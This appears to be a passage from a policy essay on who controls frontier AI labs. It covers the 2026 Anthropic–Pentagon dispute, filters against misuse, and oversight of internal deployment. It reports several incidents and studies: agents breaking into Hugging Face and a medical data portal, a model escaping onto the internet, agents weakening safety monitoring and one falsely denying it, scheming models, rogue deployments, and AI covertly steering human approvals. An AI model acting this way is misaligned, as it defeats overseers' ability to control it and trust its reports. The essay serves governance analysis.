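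Whether the executive remains accountable depends on how they refuse. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability requires both sides to recognise the standards and each other's authority, and that unilateral force doesn't count, even if people call it "holding someone accountable". So a government that threatens to seize a lab without legal basis isn't holding it to account. An executive remains accountable if they refuse openly, give reasons and accept a court's final ruling, but not if they pretend to comply and secretly supply a crippled model, even with a good motive.

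A story about the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency illustrates how secrecy can prevent accountability. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly instructed the military to clear certain presidential orders, especially nuclear ones, with him or Henry Kissinger. Many people would be glad if he did, but it would also mean that an unelected official had quietly placed himself above the president. According to TIME, the historian Stanley Kutler objected that no documents corroborate the story, and some journalists replied that Schlesinger could hardly have risked writing such orders down. An article at History News Network flatly denies the story. If Schlesinger did break the chain of command for good reasons, his secrecy has left historians unable to establish what happened or judge whether he was right.

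Openness doesn't help if the courts uphold a reckless order. The executive then has to choose between acting soundly and remaining accountable. Resigning avoids personal complicity, but it leaves the decision to a successor who may be more willing to comply.

### When the overseer is the danger

People who study accountability usually give Yudkowsky's preference for insulation less sympathy than it deserves, though some of them have supplied arguments for it. Gersen and Stephenson explain how accountability can make even a competent, well-meaning agent behave worse. The principals can't tell whether a decision was right or see directly whether the agent is any good, so they reward the decisions they expect a good agent to make. If investors believe that good executives release on time, an executive who knows that a model is dangerous will look incompetent for delaying it, and may release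 it to keep the job. Gersen and Stephenson call this pandering. They also describe persistence, in which an agent sticks to a policy after the evidence has turned against it. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, model a similar trade-off and ask when officials whom voters can't remove should decide instead.

Close supervision may also damage good motives. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, cites an experiment in which people solved puzzles over three sessions. In the third session, after the experimenter had left the room, people who had been paid in the second did fewer puzzles than people who were never paid. Paying people to solve puzzles is very different from supervising a frontier lab, and Mansbridge concludes only that more monitoring does not always improve performance. She suggests being open about facts and reasons while letting people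 deliberate in private, as the US Supreme Court does.

A little arithmetic shows when oversight does more harm than good. Let *p* be the chance that a commander decides well, *c* the chance that an overseer reverses a bad decision, and *e* the chance that the overseer reverses a good one. If both kinds of reversal matter equally, oversight helps when

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *e*

Suppose an overseer reverses 70% of commanders' bad decisions and 10% of their good ones. If the commanders are right 80% of the time, oversight helps, because 14% of all decisions are bad ones it reverses and 8% are good ones it reverses. If they are right 90% of the time, it does slight harm, because those figures become 7% and 9%. A reckless overseer who reverses half of the good decisions, and still 70% of the bad ones, does harm unless the commanders are wrong more than about 42% of the time.

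So answering to a reckless board or state can be worse than answering to no one. But *p* is hard to know. Commanders will tend to rate their own judgement highly, and if Yudkowsky was right about how hard it is to recognise good judgement on alignment, outsiders can't check their estimate.

Limiting the overseer's powers avoids part of this problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor inside each lab, paid from a pooled fund, who could halt a short published list of actions: training runs above a certain size, releases above a certain level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. With only those powers, even a reckless supervisor could not publish the weights or remove the safeguards, the interventions that the 2017 levels guarded against. The supervisor could still block a beneficial release, and anyone who thinks the world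 needs a pivotal act soon would consider such delays dangerous. The arrangement also would not protect a lab from a reckless government, because Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to start as a contract and later become law, which a government with enough votes can change.

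## Misuse and who decides what a model may be used for

A lab that plans no pivotal act still lets other people use its models, and some of those people will use them to do harm. That is a reason to care who commands the lab only if the commanders' decisions affect how much harm results. A stranger might trick a public model into helping with a biological weapon, even though the commanders tried to prevent this with rules and filters. But if a government agency uses the same model to watch millions of citizens, under a contract in which the lab agreed to this, then the commanders allowed it, and anyone who thinks the surveillance is harmful can fairly blame them.

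### Getting past the safeguards

Preventing misuse by outsiders depends mostly on engineering. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Separate safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy, though a determined criminal will ignore it. Who sits on the board doesn't change how well the training and filters work, and even a wise chief executive won't know that somebody has just found a wording that gets past a filter. Preventing theft of a model is also mostly an engineering problem, and Yudkowsky's 2017 list put it under operational security, not command.

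Commanders do affect outsider misuse through three decisions: when to release a model, how much protection to pay for, and which customers get exceptions.

A filter against misuse costs money to build and can also drive away customers, because it blocks some harmless requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year seriously try to get dangerous help from a model, and its filter stops all but ten. A second filter would stop nine of those ten, but it would also block one harmless request in 200, or five million a day if the lab answers a billion. Engineers can measure both kinds of error, but somebody with authority has to decide how many customers the lab should annoy to stop one more dangerous user. A board that is afraid of losing customers to a rival may well decide against the second filter.

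Exceptions are harder to judge from outside. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to let the agency use the model in ways suited to its mission and expertise. Few people would object to that exception, but once a lab has lifted a filter for a customer, a rogue employee of that customer no longer has to get past it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a limited monitor, which can't block anything and records risk scores that Anthropic can't see.

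### Mythos and the order of access

The timing of a release can matter more than any filter when the same request is useful to attackers and defenders. A programmer who wants to repair a software flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may both start by asking a model to find it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several government agencies before it let anyone outside the company use the model, and it later gave government partners access.

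A hypothetical example shows how much a head start can help defenders. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix five a day. If attackers get the model at the same time as defenders, they have 1,000 flaws to choose from. If they get it 100 days later, they have 500. If a less careful rival releases a similar model after 60 days, they have 700, whatever the first lab's commanders do. A restricted release therefore helps most when the lab is well ahead, and helps very little if defenders find flaws much faster than they fix them.

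It also gives some power to whoever draws up the list of early users. According to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying Mythos in April. The NSA protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, and early access could help it do both. Commanders, not filters, have to decide whether it should have had access before, say, a hospital chain or an allied government. Anthropic was making that decision while another part of the same government was trying to drive the company out of defence work.

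### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave its defence customers a looser usage policy, which by January 2026 permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for a long time nobody seems to have objected. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting while both prohibitions were in place. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

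That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained them in a series of emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

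Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

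Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He also told the company to keep serving his department for up to six months. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

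### Two laws and two rulings

The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures that month. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She made the injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay (*National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, National Law Review, 2026).

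The statute in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government argued that Anthropic could reach into Claude after deployment, but later abandoned that claim. Its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's increasingly hostile remarks in the press. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond the statute. Her ruling did not require the department to buy Claude, and the department could still choose any supplier it liked.

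The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and in April declined to suspend the designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes its reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case, but said that this designation did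 not require a "bad motive". CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported that the court also rejected Anthropic's claim that the department had retaliated against it for its views on AI safety, which Lin had accepted. Both rulings remain in force because they concern separate designations under separate laws.

The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the government can still buy it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do.

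On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, CNA reported. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

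Neither court decided whether anyone should use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

### Control after the sale

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after handing it over. If the department had broken the agreement, Anthropic might never have found out. This was much weaker control than the "veto power" over military operations that Hegseth had accused the company of trying to seize.

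Michael did describe one proposal that would have given Anthropic a part in operational decisions. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a prohibited use. If that is accurate, his alarm is understandable, because a commander would not want to need a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. But the proposal covered only exceptions to the two prohibitions, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

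A lab's chief executive may know little about how a customer uses its model. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that an American strike in the war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The military's Maven targeting system reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer isn't evidence that Claude contributed to the deaths, but it is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic couldn't see what the department did with the model. It also suggests that good intentions among a lab's leaders offer little protection once a customer has the system.

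Commanders therefore have most of their influence before the handover, when they decide how to train the model, what contract to sign and whether to supply the next version. The D.C. Circuit thought this influence was enough to make Anthropic a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges relied on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to send updates. Lin had noted that each new Claude is a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving. How far a customer has to trust a lab's commanders depends on how much such tests can detect. If a lab could hide a tendency from every test, the Pentagon would have as much reason as Yudkowsky to ask who was in charge.

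### Whether governments should decide

Many people will think that Anthropic's leaders had no right to decide any of this, since voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A commander who has planned an operation around a tool needs to know that the supplier won't then add a third prohibition. Amodei accepted part of this argument, saying publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

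But a government has different rights as a lawmaker than as a customer. If Congress passed a law on military AI, Anthropic would have to obey it or challenge it in court. The department was acting as a customer when it demanded "all lawful uses" as a contract term. In January Hegseth ordered his officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services, but that too only set the terms on which his department would buy. A customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere, as Anthropic's lawyer pointed out at the same hearing. Even Thayer allows that a company may decline the government's business. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude.

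The two prohibitions also rest on different kinds of judgement. Anthropic built and tested Claude, so it has authority on whether Claude is reliable enough to kill people without supervision. How much surveillance Americans should accept is an ordinary political question on which Anthropic has no such authority, so the democratic objection is much stronger against the ban on surveillance.

Yet a check on the state may also be most useful for surveillance, because officials can use it against the voters and opponents who are supposed to hold them to account. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, described in their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026) how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. If the law has not kept up, "all lawful uses" may include uses that the public never debated.

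A lab that refuses some of a government's requests is in effect overseeing it, so the earlier test for when oversight helps applies here too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of the uses a government asks for are acceptable, that a lab refuses 70% of the bad ones, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the lab wrongly refuses 2% of the good uses, it blocks bad uses in 3.5% of all cases and good uses in 1.9%. If it wrongly refuses 10% of the good uses, it blocks good uses in 9.5% of all cases, and the country would be better off with a lab that never refused anything. This is an argument for a few narrow prohibitions that the lab announces in advance. It also means that the value of a refusal depends on the judgement of the people who make it.

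The check is weak in any case, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The objection seems right that elected legislatures should write the general rules, but wrong if it means that a company must supply whatever the executive branch wants in the meantime. Until the rules exist, some company's leaders will decide what to sell, even if they decide to agree to every lawful use.

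### A request to stop

In December 2026 the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in an AFP story that Khaleej Times carried as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The labs' models had become good enough at mathematics to raise fears for the codes that protect everyday activity online. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to leave such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. It also quotes a British cybersecurity official, Ollie Whitehouse, who confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

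On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. They said they had promptly told the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They did not announce a halt, and argued that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries."

They may be right, because if a hostile state is about to find the same weakness, a pause would leave defenders less time to replace the old codes. But labs have used much the same argument against slowing down AI in general, and it is convenient for companies that want to continue. The NSA also has mixed motives, since it both breaks and protects codes. An outsider who doesn't know what the models found can't reliably tell who has the better case.

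Admiring Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon in February isn't enough reason to admire it for resisting the NSA in December. In February the company refused to let a customer do something it thought dangerous, whereas in December the government thought the AI companies' own research might be dangerous. Reports describe the NSA's approach as a request, so the companies' leaders still had to decide how far to comply. A Turkish summary of Axios' reporting, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, adds that the agency had also approached Google, and that nobody outside knew which companies had complied. It also says that the NSA examines unreleased models more extensively than the public had realised, and sometimes slows their development. If so, outside correction is stronger than it looks, but the public cannot judge how well it works.

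### How much of this concerns command

Misuse by strangers is only a modest reason to demand trustworthy commanders. Commanders influence such misuse through release dates, budgets and exceptions, and a regulator could set minimum standards for all three without judging whether a lab's board is wise. Permitted use is a much stronger reason. Commanders make few decisions about it, but the customers include armies and intelligence agencies, which can do more harm than almost any lone criminal and do much of their work in secret. In the earlier formula, severity and the share of mistakes left uncorrected may therefore both be high.

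This power is still far smaller than the veto over humanity's future that Yudkowsky had in mind. Anthropic's commanders could withhold only their own company's product. They put the cost of doing so at billions of dollars, and the Pentagon had another supplier the same day. Their judgement would matter more if they had no close rivals, or if every leading lab refused together.

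## Decisions to use powerful models inside the company

Once Anthropic had given Claude to the Pentagon, its leaders could not see what the military did with it. Outsiders see even less of what a lab does with its own models. No customer can complain, no contract can be disputed in court, and no public sign shows that the lab has made a decision. If ordinary governance works because outsiders find mistakes and reverse them, it should work worst for a lab's internal use of its models.

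In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers. They expected labs to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them.

### Fewer restraints and fewer witnesses

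A model inside a lab is often less restrained than the version customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that researchers commonly use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read and change the company's code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite its instructions.

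OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong protection against theft for a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, even while the model is still in development. Strong safeguards against misuse don't have to be in place until OpenAI releases the model externally. This is reasonable if the company has few employees and knows them well, but it relies on the company's judgement of them.

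Labs use these models most for AI research. A later Apollo report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), collects figures published by the companies. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) doing research and engineering at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

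Kwon and Casper therefore describe internal use as shaping everything the public later gets. A flaw in this year's internal model can end up in next year's product, because the internal model helps build that product. In the earlier formula, this influence raises the severity of a bad internal decision, and secrecy raises the share of bad decisions that nobody outside corrects.

### Two threats and five proposals

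Stix and colleagues concentrate on two ways internal use could go badly. A lab might unknowingly automate its research with a *scheming* model, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model would gain access to more and more resources without anyone detecting what it was doing. Or a lab's internal models might speed up its research so much that the lab accumulates power that nobody outside notices or restrains. That power could disrupt democratic institutions, whether or not insiders set out to use their exclusive access that way.

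The scheming scenario could happen under a well-meaning chief executive who approves a model too early, or who gives it too much access because a rival seems to be ahead.

The report recommends five measures:

- Labs should extend their safety frameworks to internal use, and test for scheming before staff start using a model.
- They should have written rules on who may use the most advanced systems and under what conditions.
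- Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, should supervise these decisions and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review.
- Labs should tell cleared staff and relevant government agencies what their internal systems can do and how they have tested and protected them.
- Labs and governments should prepare together for emergencies that get past all of this.

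All five address the companies, so a lab's commanders would set up the bodies that supervise them. Stix and colleagues attribute this focus to their report's limited scope and don't claim that companies are the best place to intervene.

### One decision at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has finished training a new agent and wants every employee to use it. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework covers agents that stay inside the company if they represent a substantial increase in the capability frontier. If it isn't clear whether this one does, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides. The process then runs roughly as follows:

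1. Staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and send the results to the advisory group.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group recommends going ahead, testing further, or changing the plan.
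4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Under the framework, the advisory group cannot "filibuster", because leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve for one year at a time. The risks at issue are of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One person can accept some remaining risk of such harm to others without their knowledge.

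Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish information about "major deployments". When only OpenAI's staff use a model, the board is the main check on the chief executive, and board members have to know enough to ask about the model.

OpenAI has since added safety reviews. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model now needs one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. The advisory group "may" review the company's determinations and the board committee may oversee them, but neither is required to.

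The hardest test of the framework so far came in August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The framework requires the company to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Some Astra training met new, stricter security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical.

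These precautions were expensive, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they amounted to the halt that the framework demanded, because OpenAI also decides what the Critical standard is and when a safeguard meets it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was at the same time rewriting the framework, as models approached or reached its critical thresholds. There may be good technical reasons for a rewrite, since OpenAI wrote the old rules before it had seen such a model. Even so, the company was revising the rules meant to restrain it just as they began to restrict what it could do.

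There was even a dispute over who does the first assessment. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks outside experts to grade AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts considered evidence from before 3 June. The table shows their findings on decision rights, with added details from OpenAI's own framework in the OpenAI entry.

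| Lab | Who decides or oversees | Main complaint about authority | Safety framework grade | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside reviews of risk reports | The company has weakened its promise to pause | B- | B |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designee, with an advisory group and a board committee | Leaders can override the advisory group | C+ | C |
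| Google DeepMind | Unclear | No evident body can halt deployment independently of executives | C | C- |

The index urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. This would help less than it seems to if leaders still appointed the group, because a chief executive who wanted a different answer could wait up to a year and appoint different people. Removing the override would also give the advisers command of decisions on which they now only advise.

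The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic highest but harshly criticized it for retreating from a commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. The institute found that OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments. A rule that applies only if rivals follow a similar one gives leaders a lot of discretion, because they also judge what their rivals are doing.

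DeepMind added internal deployment to its framework and told the institute that it had fully implemented every policy the framework required. The institute could not check such claims. Its grades mostly measure what companies have written down and disclosed, so Anthropic's B for governance isn't evidence that anyone there has ever overruled an executive.

External testing can also finish too late to prevent harm that a model could do from inside the company. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use, and that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use.

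### What outside assessors could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to an independent view of how companies use their models internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which they reason before they act), and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and let the company decide which private facts METR could disclose. It then published an overall assessment that the companies had no right to veto.

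METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without any human knowing or permitting it. It assessed whether they had the means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

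The pilot's weaknesses come mostly from the companies' control over it. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving its private information for publication. METR let companies redact what they liked and drew attention to a redaction only if it mattered greatly to the conclusions. It also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the labs. None of this makes the main finding wrong, but METR could investigate only because the labs' leaders let it, and different leaders could have refused.

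In November METR published a deeper study of one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic used for safety, but that this check was dropped partway through the study.

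Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. The threshold covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Declaring this early is the cautious choice, and Anthropic deserves some credit for it. The decision was also entirely Anthropic's, because readers cannot tell without the redacted evidence whether the company should have made the declaration in August.

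OpenAI agreed in November to let staff from four organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work as assessors inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may see, depending on the evaluation: unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised access like an employee's. An AI safety researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo can at least publish unfavourable findings, and can explain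 how redactions affect its conclusions. (Apollo is also the source of two reports on which much of this debate relies, so it now depends on OpenAI for some of its access.)

### Detection and delay

The incidents of 2026 tested how quickly labs notice that an internal system has gone wrong, and how quickly somebody with authority acts. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California has sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI had been monitoring mainly the jobs it considered most dangerous, not every job in which a model used tools. It later expanded its monitors and replayed the recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had reached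 Hugging Face.

A replay is an easy test, since the engineers knew what had happened when they built the new system. Still, it suggests that better coverage could have gained more than a day. OpenAI estimates that coverage takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. Somebody has to decide to use that computing power for monitoring instead of running more models.

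The company's rules also send the highest-priority alerts to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In September a model in training got onto the internet when it shouldn't have. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after the review began, according to the company's account in Pistillo and colleagues. If the August rule applied to this run, the response took about five times as long as the rule allows.

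OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November post, describes a new control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the remaining delay is the time people take to give the order.

People outside the company learn of incidents even later. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age reported that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. In July one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Both incidents did little direct harm, but the delays suggest how late outside correction might come after a more harmful one.

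### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper reviewed the rules as of January 2026 and found that two American states and the European Union had each taken some action on companies' internal use of powerful models.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both explicitly mention the internal use of powerful models. A covered developer must send the authorities a summary of the risks from internal use every quarter and review its safety framework every year. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law protects certain employees who report dangers, but New York's does not. New York requires developers to register, so officials at least know which companies to ask, while California had no such register.

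The EU's AI Act appears to cover a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use, but it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The accompanying code of practice requires a lab to write a detailed report on a model when placing it on the market. For a model used only inside the lab, regulators rely mainly on the lab's general safety framework, although the lab must report serious incidents throughout the model's life.

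Kwon and Casper found three kinds of gap, one of which concerns what the laws cover. The state laws apply certain duties to models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. In Europe, a lab could argue that an agent working on AI research falls under the research exemption, although the exemption is meant to be narrow.

Another gap arises because product law is written for finished products that go on sale on a particular day, whereas engineers can retrain an internal model and connect it to new tools every week. The state laws do not specify which changes require a new disclosure between reports. In Europe, the provider decides whether a change is "material" enough to need a new assessment.

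The last gap, probably the most important, is regulators' lack of information. They receive summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither state law gave them an independent way to verify what a lab reports. They also cannot easily ask about a system they don't know exists. A 2025 federal bill would have let officials demand code and model weights, but its penalties applied only to models a company releases.

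So the laws give outsiders some way to learn of a bad internal decision, usually after the lab has made it and in the lab's own words, but they leave the decision with the lab. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to match the California and EU rules, likewise keeps the Preparedness Framework as its approach to the most serious risks.

### Who authorises the agents

A lab has to decide whether people may use a model and also what the model may do without anyone's approval. Pistillo and colleagues call the transfer of research work, review and decisions to AI agents "Handoff".

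Anthropic has already handed much of its development work to Claude. It reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that went into its codebase. It also classifies 26% of its AI research and development as "led" by Claude, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude agents complete most of a task from a general instruction, while people supervise and approve the result.

Review is moving to agents as well. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Software filters these first, and people read about 50. Most of the rest are probably harmless. But if an emergency produced 5,000 flags that people had to read, reading them would take nearly two years at the normal pace. A company would presumably speed up, but nobody outside knows how much faster it could go.

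Authorisation is the part of decision-making that has moved least from people to AI agents. *Handoff* finds in its detailed account that the most consequential approvals still belong to senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists, Responsible Scaling Officers and safety committees. Its summary goes further, suggesting that agents are already taking over safety and deployment decisions. It is unclear which approvals the companies have promised to reserve for people. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions", but hasn't specified them.

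Pistillo and colleagues want each lab to publish a list that could include large training runs, internal deployments, shutdowns and any weakening of oversight. ABC News reported in October that in two cases OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. No human commander had decided to weaken the monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied what it had done.

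Requiring human approval may not be much of a safeguard either. In one trial that the report cites, 86% of people's choices matched the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have chosen that option anyway, but people do sign long documents without reading them carefully, especially when tired. The report suggests that a lab could test its executives by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many they reject. The idea comes from airport security, where officials test screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays.

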